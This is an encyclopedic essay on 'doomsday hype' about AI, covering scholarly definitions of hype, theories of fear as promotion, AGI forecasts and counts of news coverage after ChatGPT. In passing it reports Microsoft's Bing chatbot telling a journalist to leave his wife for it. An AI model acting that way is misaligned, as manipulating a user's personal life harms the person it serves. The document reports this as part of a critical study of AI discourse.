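# Doomsday hype about artificial intelligence

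## What doomsday hype means

Doomsday hype about artificial intelligence (AI) is publicity that exaggerates how powerful AI will soon become and emphasizes catastrophe. Critics took up this and similar phrases after the company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, the idea that AI might wipe out humanity had made front pages and been discussed at an international summit in Britain. Some of the most prominent warnings came from people building the technology, and critics began to suspect that the warnings were also a way of advertising it.

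Calling a warning doomsday hype both describes and condemns it. The critic means that the warning is loud, that the evidence does not support it, and often that somebody profits from it. Any of these can be true without the others. A warning may get heavy news coverage and be true, a company may profit from a warning that its chief executive believes for good reason, and a warning that nobody reads or profits from may be nonsense. Much of the dispute over AI doom comes from people who establish one of these points and assume they have established the others.

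### Hype

In everyday speech, hype is overdone publicity. In *Notes on Hype*, the media scholar Devon Powers (2012) defined it more precisely as "a state of anticipation generated through the circulation of promotion", which ends in a "crisis of value". Circulation means that a message travels from press release to review to argument among fans, changing and raising expectations at each step. Promotion includes advertising and anything else that appears to promote something, whether or not its maker meant it to. Value can be money, reputation or attention. The crisis comes when the promoted thing cannot meet expectations. Powers takes most of her cases from pop music, including the Black Kids, a Florida band that went from a small festival to praise in the national press within months in 2007, on the strength of four recorded songs, and soon had an industry blog demanding that somebody stop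 the hype.

Powers also notes that people who call something "hype" are alleging a kind of fraud and setting themselves apart from those who fell for it. The media researcher Peter Vasterman had tried to avoid this accusation with a neutral concept, "media-hype", meaning a self-reinforcing wave of news set off by one event. Researchers can identify such a wave without first proving that the coverage was unwarranted. Powers doubts that they can avoid that judgment for long, because recognizing hype always takes more than counting stories.

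Her own definition, though, is more useful in hindsight than for assessing a warning on the day it appears, because the crisis of value comes at the end. It also includes no test of whether the promoted claim went beyond the evidence. *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, by the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022), is more helpful there because it treats hype as inappropriate exaggeration in science communication.

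On Intemann's account, an exaggeration is hype only if it is inappropriate. It is inappropriate when it keeps a particular audience from getting what it needs (a patient needs reliable predictions more than enthusiasm), or when the evidence is too weak given the consequences of being wrong. Both tests involve values as well as facts, and neither requires a lie or an intention to mislead. Going beyond the data is not enough to make a claim inappropriate, since all science does that. One of her examples is a 2016 *Washington Post* story about a stem cell trial in stroke patients. The trial had eighteen participants and was designed to test safety, not benefit. The article mentioned both facts, but its headline was about "stunned" researchers and a patient who could walk again, so readers could easily conclude that the treatment worked, which nobody had yet shown. Leaving things out can mislead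 readers in the same way.

Intemann reserves "hype" for exaggeration of benefits and calls the pessimistic kind "alarmism". On her usage, "doomsday hype" would be nearly a contradiction. Other scholars use the term differently, as she acknowledges. Peter Weingart applies it to a 1995 news story which reported that 60 million Americans on a class of blood pressure drugs might be raising their risk of a heart attack by 60 percent. The story left out that the studies concerned short-acting versions at high doses, and that the danger fell mainly on people who already had heart disease. Some patients stopped taking their medicine. *The hype effect* reports an experiment in which 622 people in the United States watched AI news videos about either self-driving cars or finance. It likewise treats the strength of the hype and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad as separate variables.

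The wider usage suits AI better because promises and threats often rest on the same claim about the technology's power, and unrelated terms would hide that. The two sometimes appear in the same sentence. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a successful transition to superintelligence was perhaps the most important, "and hopeful, and scary", project in history.

### Existential risk, artificial general intelligence and p(doom)

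Nearly every warning uses the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. In *VET*, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) describes AGI as AI that can match or surpass people at nearly all tasks. Superintelligence usually means AI well beyond that level.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that no later generation could overthrow. Morris uses the term only for extinction. She uses "catastrophic risk" for disasters that harm large numbers of people, often because someone misuses a powerful system to design weapons or commit serious cybercrime.

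A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. Morris reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts his near 100 percent, and that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has given 10, 20 and 50 percent in different interviews. These figures are hard to compare because interviewers rarely ask which disaster is meant, or by when. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2035 is far more alarmed than someone who sees a 10 percent chance that civilization will collapse in any way at any time.

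### Where the term comes from

Clea Bourne, who studies promotion at Goldsmiths, University of London, brought the term "doomsday hype" into the academic literature on AI ethics in *AI hype, promotional culture, and affective capitalism* (2024). She uses it for a change of tone in mid-2023, when, in her view, the technology sector turned from years of excitement to a campaign of fear. She counts the British government's AI safety summit of that year as part of it. She does not formally define the term. For the older idea, she points to James Bennett's 2010 book *The Doomsday Lobby*, which she also cites on the lobbying that won money for space exploration and defense technology after the Second World War.

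Bourne uses the phrase for a promotional tactic, so it implies a motive. Her article is about how fear serves markets and states, and she does not examine whether any of the feared events might happen. Similar phrases appear in popular writing. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* refers to "end-of-days hype" around AI firms and contrasts it with wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing.

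Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the related term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay on Medium. It means criticism that accepts promoters' claims about a technology's power but turns the promised benefits into dangers, and so advertises the product it attacks. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, an essay from the University of Arts and Design in Karlsruhe, applies the term to press coverage of a March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The essay calls criti-hype parasitic on the hype it criticizes. Vice's podcast page *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* describes criti-hype as "a kind of techno doomerism".

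Criti-hype is criticism that borrows a seller's claims. It covers social media and genetics as well as AI, and the dangers it describes need not be apocalyptic. According to UMBAU, Vinsel's examples include Shoshana Zuboff's work on surveillance capitalism, which is about companies that watch and steer their customers. Doomsday hype can come directly from the seller, or from someone who worked out the danger independently. The two overlap when a critic takes a company's forecast of near-magical AI at face value and adds that it will kill everyone.

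Dan Kotliar's *Can't stop the hype* (2025) proposes the STATE typology, which distinguishes five types of AI hype, along with six heuristics for identifying and exploring it. Kotliar wants researchers to find out what actually happens in the "revolutions" that AI allegedly brings, and to treat hype as something that both shapes those events and obscures them.

*The Dangers of AI Hype*, an E-International Relations essay that starts from Kotliar, sets out its own four types of hype: Bloom (a better life), Boom (economic growth), Gloom (disinformation and arms races) and Doom. Doom hype is the idea that AI may end humanity, and the essay ascribes it to everyone who calls for a moratorium on AI development and to those who would not trust AI with nuclear arsenals. This comes closer to an explicit definition than Bourne does, but it is too broad, since it would include a general who wants a human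 to keep control of the launch codes. The essay treats every hype as a vision of the future driven by extreme hope or fear, regardless of whether the evidence supports that vision.

Morris sorts public talk about AI into four narratives, using three scales: valence (whether AI is good or bad), effectiveness (how capable it is) and trajectory (how fast it will improve and spread). "AI Doom" combines negative valence with high effectiveness and a fast trajectory. "AI Hype" differs from it only in being positive. The other two narratives are Denial and Normalcy. She believes that all four exaggerate something, but she argues for this separately, after placing them on the scales.

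### A working definition

Morris's separation is worth keeping. A statement about AI is doomsday hype if it meets three conditions:

- **Capability:** it attributes extreme powers to AI, now or by some date.
- **Catastrophe:** it puts disaster on a very large scale at the center.
- **Exaggeration:** it presents the powers or the disaster as more certain, nearer or greater than the evidence at the time supports.

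A reader can check the capability and catastrophe conditions against the text. It will sometimes be unclear what counts as extreme, or whether one grim paragraph near the end counts as emphasis, but two people using the same written instructions could agree on most of a thousand articles. An account that meets both conditions is an existential-risk narrative if the disaster is extinction or something close to it, but meeting them doesn't settle whether the account is also hype.

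Whether a text exaggerates depends on the facts it describes, so close reading alone can't settle the question. The sentence "AI will be able to do most office work within three years" would have been a reckless guess in 2015, but in 2026 serious people defend it as a forecast. Anyone coding the two texts would have to code them identically. The charge of hype also depends on the facts. UMBAU dismisses the central claim of the 2023 pause letter as nonsense, on the ground that ChatGPT is a text generator without consciousness. This is a verdict about machine learning, and whether it is correct depends on what such systems turn out to be able to do, on which consciousness has no obvious bearing. Morris worries that Doom narratives lead the public to overestimate "extremely low-probability events". She may be right, but the charge depends on the probability being extremely low, which people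 who put it at 20 percent dispute.

A further difficulty is that, as Intemann points out, the evidence one needs depends on how serious an error would be. Her test case is the biologist Patricia Hunt, who noticed in 1998 that the eggs of her laboratory mice were deteriorating. Somebody had washed their plastic cages with the wrong detergent, and the plastic was releasing bisphenol A, a chemical that manufacturers also used in baby bottles. Hunt warned the public on the basis of a very limited study in mice, and the plastics industry called her an alarmist. Intemann replies that Hunt was not an alarmist if even limited evidence of harm to infants is reason enough to warn the public.

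This reasoning could excuse almost any warning of human extinction. Suppose a precaution costs C and would reliably prevent a disaster that costs L, and let p be the probability of the disaster without the precaution. On a simple expected-cost calculation, the precaution is worth taking whenever pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. If the disaster is a thousand times as costly as the precaution, a probability of just over 0.1 percent is enough. As L grows, the threshold approaches zero, so even very weak evidence would seem to justify a warning.

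The threshold determines when people should act, but it does not raise p. Someone with grounds for a probability of 1 percent can say "the chance is about 1 percent, and that is reason enough to regulate" without exaggerating. If the same person says "AI will kill us", they claim more than the evidence supports, even if the regulation is sensible. High stakes can justify speaking up early, but not misstating the probability.

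The definition leaves out motive, which some scholars would include. In *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how ChatGPT became a sensation, Jascha Bareis (2026) adds opportunism to Powers's definition. His "hypers" exploit the uncertainty of the future for attention and investment. He compares them to the bullshitter in Harry Frankfurt's philosophical essay, who, unlike the liar, is indifferent to whether what he says is true. That may well describe some people in the industry. But if motive is part of the definition, one has to know a speaker's motive before applying the word, and a sincere prophet is exempt no matter how wild the prophecy. Intemann's approach allows that people can exaggerate in good faith, so one can judge the claim first and then ask who gains from it.

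### Four statements

The following statements are invented.

| Statement | Capability | Catastrophe | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher: "I put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at about 5 percent, for the reasons below." | Yes, as a possibility | Yes | Depends on the reasons |
| A headline: "AI will wipe out humanity by 2035, scientist warns." In the interview underneath, the scientist gives a 10 percent chance and no date. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
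| A company: "Within two years our model will outthink every doctor alive and make disease a memory." | Yes | No | Yes, unless the company has remarkable evidence |
| A security expert: "Within three years AI agents will be able to shut down a country's hospitals, and somebody will use them to do it." Three years later it happens. | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the expert knew at the time |

The researcher's estimate is the case people most often misclassify. It sounds like doomsday hype because it is about extinction, and a newspaper could easily turn it into hype. But the estimate comes with reasons that readers can check. If those reasons are good, it is an ordinary risk assessment on an alarming subject. It is an exaggeration, however calmly it is stated, if they support only a one in ten thousand chance.

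A careful reader who knows nothing about AI can compare the headline with its source and see that an editor changed "may" to "will" and added a date. The comparison doesn't show whether the scientist's 10 percent was itself too high or too low, so the headline doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that exaggeration is never visible on the page.

The company's promise is positive hype. Like the warnings, it assumes a very capable system. If the system could outthink every doctor alive, people would soon ask what else it could do.

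The security expert's warning could have been hype even though it came true. If she had taken the date from a thriller, she exaggerated and was lucky. If she had watched AI agents break into one test network after another, faster each month, the warning may have been sound when she gave it, and it would have been just as sound if the attack had never come. Similarly, a person who gave a disaster a 10 percent chance has not been shown wrong when it fails to arrive, though a long series of such warnings without a disaster would begin to count against the forecaster.

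The example has to be an attack on hospitals because nobody would be left to confirm a warning of extinction. Whatever the true risk, every extinction warning on record will either have failed to come true or still be open. A useful test against events therefore has to check intermediate predictions, especially those about what AI would be able to do by a given year.

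## How it differs from positive technology hype

Promises and warnings about AI usually start from the same forecast. According to an essay for the Social Science Research Council, optimists and "doomers" both expect a "Singularity", when machines overtake human intelligence and an "intelligence explosion" follows, and they disagree only about whether it will bring abundance or disaster. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* describes alarmed talk about AI as an "inverse cousin" of the hype that follows every big new thing. *The mechanisms of AI hype and its planetary and social costs* (Markelius, Wright and colleagues, 2024) traces both alarm and hype to the habit of treating machines as though they had intentions and feelings, which can make people fear AI too much or put too much faith in it.

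Several scholars think doomsday hype differs from ordinary hype in more than its negative predictions. Some argue that fear reaches audiences that excitement cannot, and others that promoters need hope and fear together.

### Fear as a sales technique

Bourne describes a three-step mechanism taken from Dembek, a researcher on emotions in markets. Promotion first detaches an emotion from the person who feels it and the situation that produced it. It then turns the emotion into something with commercial value. Finally, it attaches the emotion to a product, service or idea and puts it back into circulation. Dembek holds that an emotion can influence other people only in this last form, so the third step is the one that helps to generate hype.

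In a hypothetical case, a translator is afraid because her best client has stopped calling. A software company learns from a survey that many translators feel the same, and it builds a campaign around professionals who "get left behind". The fear that the campaign presents alongside a subscription price no longer has anything to do with her client, and the company can use it to sell to accountants who weren't worried before.

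Social media makes the third step easier because people pass on posts that make them feel something. Bourne thinks the largest technology companies can even create a hype cycle when they want one and sustain it "perhaps indefinitely", because they own the platforms and the biggest advertising space in the world. Her own list of past hypes counts against this. It includes Google Glass, failed social networks from Google and Amazon, and the metaverse, which had still not caught on. The companies behind these products had plenty of ways to promote them but could not make people want them.

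In her account, promoters appeal to investors through trust, to consumers through fun and to governments through fear. Nobody knows what an AI start-up will earn, so investors have to rely on belief. Venture capital firms, which buy into young companies and typically sell after five years or more, then have to persuade the next buyer to believe too. Consumers are offered chatbots that seem cute and servile, or images like the "avocado chair" that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E drew in 2021, which people shared widely on social media. The fun was useful to OpenAI too, since people who played with the free version supplied it with training data.

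Much of that fear is about China. During Donald Trump's first presidency, the United States began to worry openly about losing a technological race, and Eric Schmidt, a venture capitalist and former head of Google, came to lead a fund meant to help Washington win it. Fear of AI itself appears in Bourne's account only in mid-2023. She treats the two fears as one technique, but they push governments in opposite directions. A minister who fears that China will build the technology first has a reason to spend money and go easy on regulation, while one who fears that nobody will survive it has a reason to slow down. A lobbyist could combine the two by arguing that only one company can build the technology safely, and only if it does so before Beijing. That claim is more specific than the claim that fear sells, and it would need its own evidence.

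Promoters also use fear to sell AI to people outside government. On KQED, the sociologist Alex Hanna described how they tell managers that competitors will overtake them, teachers that they are failing to prepare their students, students that they will fall behind their classmates, and workers who do things the old way that everyone will outpace them. These pitches are positive hype because they promise a product that works wonderfully, but they rely on fear. Bourne concedes that separate categories don't capture how emotions rise and fall. The two kinds of hype differ in whether people fear being without the technology or fear the technology itself.

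### Apocalypse and salvation together

Bareis takes a different approach, treating the apocalypse as the last stage in how one product became famous. He studied the websites of six chatbots, including earlier versions recovered from the Internet Archive, as well as statements by 17 prominent figures and 86 New York Times articles published between November 2022 and August 2024. The 17 include Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, but also Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural network research, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Bareis coded the metaphors, motifs and stories in this material and arranged them into four "building blocks" of the chatbot hype.

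Bareis calls the first strategic ignorance. OpenAI invited visitors to "Ask me anything", which presented ChatGPT as a store of knowledge, although it had learned to predict sequences of words and often got its facts wrong. The second is the weird and eerie. The Times journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told him that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife for it. The third is the battle, a story of technology giants racing one another, which Bareis found the newspaper promoted more eagerly than the companies did. The Times ran a headline about an "A.I. Arms Race", while Google's Sundar Pichai told its reporter that the word "race" sometimes concerned him.

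The last block is crossing the line of the normal, in which AI leads either to an apocalypse or to something like a religious calling. Bareis includes here the open letters of 2023, which warn of lost control and extinction. The religious side comes mostly from beliefs he attributes to many of the 17: that they want to save the future of the human race, and that settling other planets may be part of this. The pairing matters to his argument because he defines hype as the staging of a "commendable" development whose value somebody exaggerates. A warning of extinction alone presents nothing commendable, so by his definition it becomes hype only when a promise comes with it.

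Bareis's first building block depends on a judgment about the technology. He argues that everything a language model writes is fictional because the model works by predicting words. This doesn't follow, since knowing how a system produces answers isn't enough to know how often they are right. Bareis himself notes that by early 2025 many chatbots could look things up on the web. OpenAI may well have oversold the ChatGPT of 2022, but judging by how much requires knowing its error rates.

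*Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) tries to explain why doom and salvation work so well together. It argues that prominent voices on AI re-enact the role of the Hebrew Bible's prophets, whether they know it or not. Those prophets spoke to communities suffering war and exile under great empires, and they announced destruction and rescue together. Even the grimmest prophets gave grounds for hope, because a god who sends warnings has not given up on the people. The term "prophetic memory" refers to this template. Audiences carry it without noticing, so a speaker who fits it gains authority without having to argue for it.

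Harari's warning that AI might extinguish "the light of consciousness itself" resembles Jeremiah's vision of heavens that "had no light". Altman wrote in 2022 that people could cure all human diseases and colonize space, and the next year he signed a statement about extinction. Elon Musk, who has spoken of AI destroying civilization, joked at the launch of an armored-looking truck that Tesla had "the finest in Apocalypse technology".

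Other parallels are weak. The authors interpret Altman's phrase "we'll see in the coming years" as a prophet's "seeing", though he was predicting that somebody would challenge Google in web search. They admit that the phrase may sound commonplace but argue that the speaker's position makes the difference. Harari denies being a prophet, and they answer that Amos denied it too. If both playing the prophet and refusing to play him confirm the theory, it's hard to think of a famous person talking about AI who would count against it. The authors also searched for AI together with words such as "apocalypse" and "end times", which made apocalyptic language certain to turn up. They acknowledge that they wanted texts for interpretation and not a full survey, so their study can't show how common such language is.

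They also say that none of their subjects explicitly invokes the biblical tradition, but at least some speakers draw on it consciously. The claim is a poor fit for the investor Peter Thiel, who is on their list. According to The New York Times' *Could AI be the next Jesus?*, Thiel predicted on a podcast that a figure would emerge who promises safety and salvation from rapid technological change. The writer Paul Kingsnorth later predicted the opposite on the same show, that the technology itself would produce "Antichrist-like" beings.

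A deeper difficulty is that true warnings have the same form. The Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse* lists the stages of an apocalyptic story, which include a tribulation, a crisis in which human survival is at stake, an intervention and a utopia. The intervention may come from a god, or from scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Without the utopia, nearly any serious warning that comes with advice has this form. A cardiologist who tells a patient that his arteries are closing and that an operation would save him is also predicting doom, offering salvation and presenting herself as the one who sees the danger. The patient should ask for the scan, because he can't judge from the form of her warning whether she is right.

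### A future that never falls due

Ordinary hype ends when the product goes on sale and people find out what it does. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that hype about AGI doesn't end this way. He coins the term "deep hype" for this long-running pattern of overpromising about the transformation of civilization. Because the promises extend into an undefined future, they are almost impossible to check in the present, which lets them keep attracting money and attention.

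Belsunces Gonçalves bases his argument on statements and documents by leading figures in AGI, in which he identifies nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, rivalry between states, human survival and ethics. Vagueness helps AGI's promoters because they can change the promise, whereas a narrow technology such as insulin either works or fails, and a failure is hard to recover from. Even the definition of AGI can be financial. Belsunces Gonçalves cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to treat AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits.

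Predicting catastrophe is part of deep hype, not a reaction against it. Its promoters exaggerate the dangers along with the benefits, he argues, and the dangers serve as "wishful worries", David Brock's term for problems that would be nice to have instead of the ones people actually have. Technology leaders who worry publicly about a godlike machine look like responsible guardians of the future. Such warnings can also create a market. Altman's other venture, Worldcoin, offers proof of identity and a financial network for the age of AI, so he is selling a remedy for a problem his main company helps create.

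The theory is weakest on time. In this account, AGI is always near enough to require investment now and far enough away that nobody has to deliver it, yet the paper quotes people who named dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026, or much later. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has pointed to 2030. Altman's "a few thousand days" to superintelligence, counted from September 2024, is vaguer, since it could mean 2030 or 2038, but it still has an end. People can't now check a promise to colonize the galaxy, but in 2028 they will be able to check what AI can do.

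Belsunces Gonçalves also says that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but he doesn't compare the forecasts with the dates of funding rounds, and Legg made his forecast more than a decade before the investment boom. He wrongly places the March 2023 pause letter six days after a Senate hearing that took place in May, and says this sequence set off worldwide coverage. The larger problem is that he calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible" after describing its feasibility as a matter of strong controversy. If its feasibility is still disputed, it is too early to call AGI a fiction.

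### The two kinds compared

The table sets out typical cases. Real statements often mix the columns.

| | Positive hype | Doomsday hype |
|---|---|---|
| Capability claim | AI will soon match or surpass people at nearly everything | The same |
| Emotion | Hope, trust and fun, with fear of missing out | Dread, sometimes with awe |
| Main audience | Investors, employers, customers | Governments, voters, news readers |
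| Response it encourages | Invest, buy, adopt, leave the industry alone | Pause, regulate, pay for safety work, or trust a "careful" company |
| Time horizon | The next product, stretching to decades for AGI | A few years to a century, often with no date |
| How failure shows | The product disappoints, and buyers or investors leave | Nothing happens |
| Who bears the cost of error | Buyers, investors, people subjected to tools that don't work | People who go without the benefits, or whose present problems get less attention |

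The two differ most in how they fail. Positive hype ends in Powers's crisis of value. Doomsday hype has no such moment. A year without disaster may even mean that people listened and prevented it, so a warning that works looks like a false alarm. Only the claim about AI's capabilities fails in the same way in both. If AI can do no more in 2040 than it could in 2026, both the promises and the warnings will look foolish.

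The harms don't divide as neatly as the last row suggests. Markelius and colleagues blame AI hype for pressure on energy and natural resources and for growing inequality. They define hype as a global fixation on AI, whether hopeful or fearful, so they say that calls to slow AI down contribute to it too. But a call to slow down would add to those harms only if it increased interest in AI without persuading people. If governments acted on it, companies would presumably build fewer data centers.

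Someone who wrongly dismisses a promise about AI loses its benefits, but wrongly dismissing a warning may mean that everyone loses everything. Promoters also present the failure to build AI as a catastrophe. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has written that any slowdown in AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

### "AI will do most jobs"

Doomsday hype and positive hype can both start from the same claim, for example that by a certain year AI will be able to do most of the work people are now paid for, about as well and more cheaply.

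In the positive version, abundance follows. Altman expects the price of many goods to fall dramatically, and Tech Policy Press' *Future Fatigue* quotes his promise of "shared prosperity to a degree that seems unimaginable today". Investors who hear this think of a market as large as the world's payroll, and employers think of savings on their own payroll, so both have a reason to spend money soon.

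In the doomsday version, people lose their wages, then their bargaining power, and finally any say in what happens, because neither companies nor states need them. The last step might be extinction, or people might find themselves "subservient to an alien intelligence", as Harari warns. The natural response is to stop developing AI, or at least to regulate it. But fear can also attract investment. Bourne quotes a market analyst who reasoned that if investors expect AI to take all the jobs and then the world, the only way they can hedge "is by owning the damn robots".

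Neither ending follows from the capability claim. Abundance for all requires that somebody share the gains, and catastrophe requires that people lose control, of the machines or of whoever owns them. Write C for the claim that AI will be able to do most jobs by the chosen year. The probability of a disaster that comes about in this way is

P(C) × P(disaster, given C).

In an invented example, if C has a 50 percent chance and disaster has a 10 percent chance given C, the chance of C leading to disaster is 5 percent. If shared prosperity has a 60 percent chance given C, the chance of C leading to prosperity is 30 percent. If better models then persuade someone to raise the chance of C to 80 percent, the chance of disaster rises to 8 percent and the chance of prosperity to 48 percent. Progress in AI therefore makes the threat and the promise more credible in the same proportion, but does not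 help anyone judge which to expect. A critic who shows that C is exaggerated weakens the case for both.

People have exaggerated AI's capabilities before. Markelius and colleagues recall the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who said that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". They also quote Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Hinton was then expecting the technology to improve medicine. His expectations of it were still high in 2023, but by then he was asking how people would survive machines "much more intelligent than us".

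Some critics reject outright the claim that AI will replace all our jobs. Penguin answers it with "LOL" in its description of *The AI Con*, a book by the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, and treats such fears as symptoms of the hype that companies use to turn meaningful work into bad work. That may be a fair account of what some companies are doing, but it doesn't address what AI will be able to do.

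### Motive and truth

These accounts explain well why fear spreads once somebody has voiced it. People share emotional posts, editors need headlines, and a machine that escapes human control makes a better story than a dispute over who owns the data. Bareis complains that the Times often turned interview remarks into bold headlines without their context. A newspaper can do that to a sincere scientist as easily as to someone with a product to sell.

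Several papers also make claims about what the speakers want, which their method cannot establish. Bareis's charge that the speakers are indifferent to the truth rests on what they published. Someone who fears extinction and someone who finds the subject useful can sign the same statement, and analyzing its metaphors won't distinguish between them.

Bareis notes that none of the companies stopped developing AI after the pause letter. This looks like hypocrisy, and may have been, but he also quotes Hinton's explanation that Google had to respond to Bing because a company that exists to make profits can't let a rival take over search. An executive who believes that somebody else will build a dangerous technology anyway may keep building it while dreading the result. That may be a poor excuse, but it isn't indifference to the truth. Bareis also reports that big technology companies lobbied against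 a California safety bill that the Center for AI Safety, the organization behind the 2023 extinction statement, had helped to draft. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies and the center share a motive.

Better evidence would include private messages, differences between what a company tells investors and what it tells regulators, and cases where someone suffered for giving a warning. Researchers in the field don't all assume they know the answer. STS Italia's *Panel 11* (2025), a call for papers from hype scholars, invites work on both the "intentional production" of hype and its "unintentional emergence".

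Even a proven motive wouldn't show that a warning is false. If a company that sells flood barriers says the river is rising, it is sensible to get a measurement from somebody else. Lagerkvist and colleagues end with a similar point. One biblical test of a false prophet is whether his predictions fail, and they conclude that events will show which of the AI prophets are true.

Bareis instead thinks the best defense is to ignore the people who drive hype or challenge their standing to speak, because disputing the plausibility of their claims also draws attention to them. This might work well against a fraud, but it would work just as well against someone who was right, and a public that followed the advice would have no way of finding out which it had silenced.

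Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, raised this difficulty with Bareis, Belsunces Gonçalves and the South African journalist Marché Arends. He mentioned the latest models and the arrival of AI agents, and asked how the study of hype keeps up with real advances. Bareis replied that the first question is what AI is meant to solve. Arends asked what harm it does to people, and spoke of those who earn 25 cents an hour training models. These are good questions, but they don't answer his, and without an answer it is impossible to say which forecasts are hype. Earlier in the conversation, Arends had called the idea that AI will take everyone's jobs a malignant narrative, arguing that humans train AI and AI needs humans. That doesn't rule out job losses, since humans also built the power loom, which put weavers out of work.

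### Whether hype is the wrong target

Some critics of the industry think that arguing over exaggeration is a distraction in itself. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, define AI hype as a "lie of exaggeration", a promise that a tool can do something it can't. They accept that there is plenty of it. Their complaint is that if all of it vanished tomorrow, hardly any problem would be solved, and their list of inadequate criticisms includes "declaring AI doomerism advertising". (The edited version, Liberal Currents' *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, drops that item but keeps snake oil, bubbles and cons.)

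They argue from cases in which a flawed tool still serves its user's purpose. The US State Department has used AI to scan social media posts and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech it dislikes. The software will flag the wrong people, but if the aim is to frighten foreigners into silence, unpredictable mistakes help. Political propaganda is similar, since the people who spread AI-generated images of Trump as the next pope don't need anyone to mistake the images for photographs.

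Blix and Glimmer's third case is the claim that AI will replace workers. It advertises AI to investors and corporate customers, but it also threatens the workers, and can hold down their pay as long as they believe that replacement is possible. The tool need not be as good as they are. Blix and Glimmer compare it to flat-pack furniture and fast fashion, which took over much of the market by being a little worse and a lot cheaper. Their argument is a forecast based on supply and demand, and they give no measurements of wages. Still, the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and it reveals a weakness in criticism that stops at "the machine can't really do your job".

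This argument doesn't extend to extinction. A mediocre system can frighten a student or undercut a paralegal, and it might start a war by accident if somebody connected it to the wrong weapons. But in most existential-risk narratives, the catastrophe comes from a system that outwits the people trying to control it, which a mediocre system can't do. Whether these warnings are sound therefore depends almost entirely on what AI can do, the technical question that Blix and Glimmer want to move away from. They also answer that question in passing. People talk of language models "plotting and scheming", they write, "as if they could do any of that". This is a claim about AI's limits, of the kind they advise other critics not to rely on, and it needs testing like any other.

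## What counts of news coverage show

People who complain about doomsday hype tend to assume that the news is full of it. Researchers can check this with a content analysis, in which they collect many articles, write rules for what to look for, and have people or software apply the rules and count the matches. Several teams have done this for the months around ChatGPT's release.

The counts all show that reports about the dangers of AI multiplied after November 2022, mostly because coverage of AI grew overall. Much of the danger reported was everyday harm, such as fraud. Extinction made up a small part of the coverage in the studies that counted it separately, and none of the counts measures how much of that part was exaggerated.

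### Six months before ChatGPT and six months after

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, gathered 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. The articles date from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, six months either side of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The sites are American, British and Indian, and include the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. The team wanted to know what the general public reads, so it chose popular sites over prestigious ones and dropped sites that require a subscription, including The New York Times and The Washington Post.

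The team took the 49,120 sentences in these articles that mention AI and used software to label them with semantic frames. A semantic frame is a type of situation with a set of roles, such as a sale with a seller, a buyer and goods. In one sentence from the data, "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" evokes a frame called Warning. The artists fill the role of Speaker, and the thing they warn against fills the role of Topic. The frame records that somebody is giving a warning, who it is and what it is about, while a count of gloomy words would show only that the sentence is negative.

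The "warning" frame doesn't measure how severe the danger is. It covers both artists' objections to an image generator and a physicist's fear for humanity's survival.

Ryazanov and colleagues identified 19 frames connected with danger, including Weapon, Theft, Killing and Catastrophe. At least one of them appeared in 37.7 percent of articles before ChatGPT's release and 44.8 percent afterwards. Warning grew most, tripling its share of all frames. The share of Catastrophe, the frame one might most expect in doomsday coverage, fell slightly. Its count rose from 65 to 442, a 6.8-fold increase, while the count of all frames rose 7.6-fold.

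Frames for statements and for people in leading positions also became more common, so more of the coverage seems to have reported what executives, politicians and experts said. The team didn't check who the speakers were.

A sentence can contain a danger frame without presenting AI as the danger, as when it describes software that helps the police catch a thief. Two coders therefore read 400 randomly chosen danger sentences, half from before ChatGPT and half from after, and judged what part AI played in each. One coder saw AI as the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other coder's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. They disagreed about a fair number of individual sentences, but both found a rise much too large to be an accident of sampling.

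Fraud and abuse explain much of the rise. Newspapers reported on swindlers using chatbots to write better emails and pupils using them to cheat. Sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled as a share of the sample, from 13 to 28 percent by one coder's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's. These vague threats account for about half of the total rise in one coder's results and two fifths in the other's.

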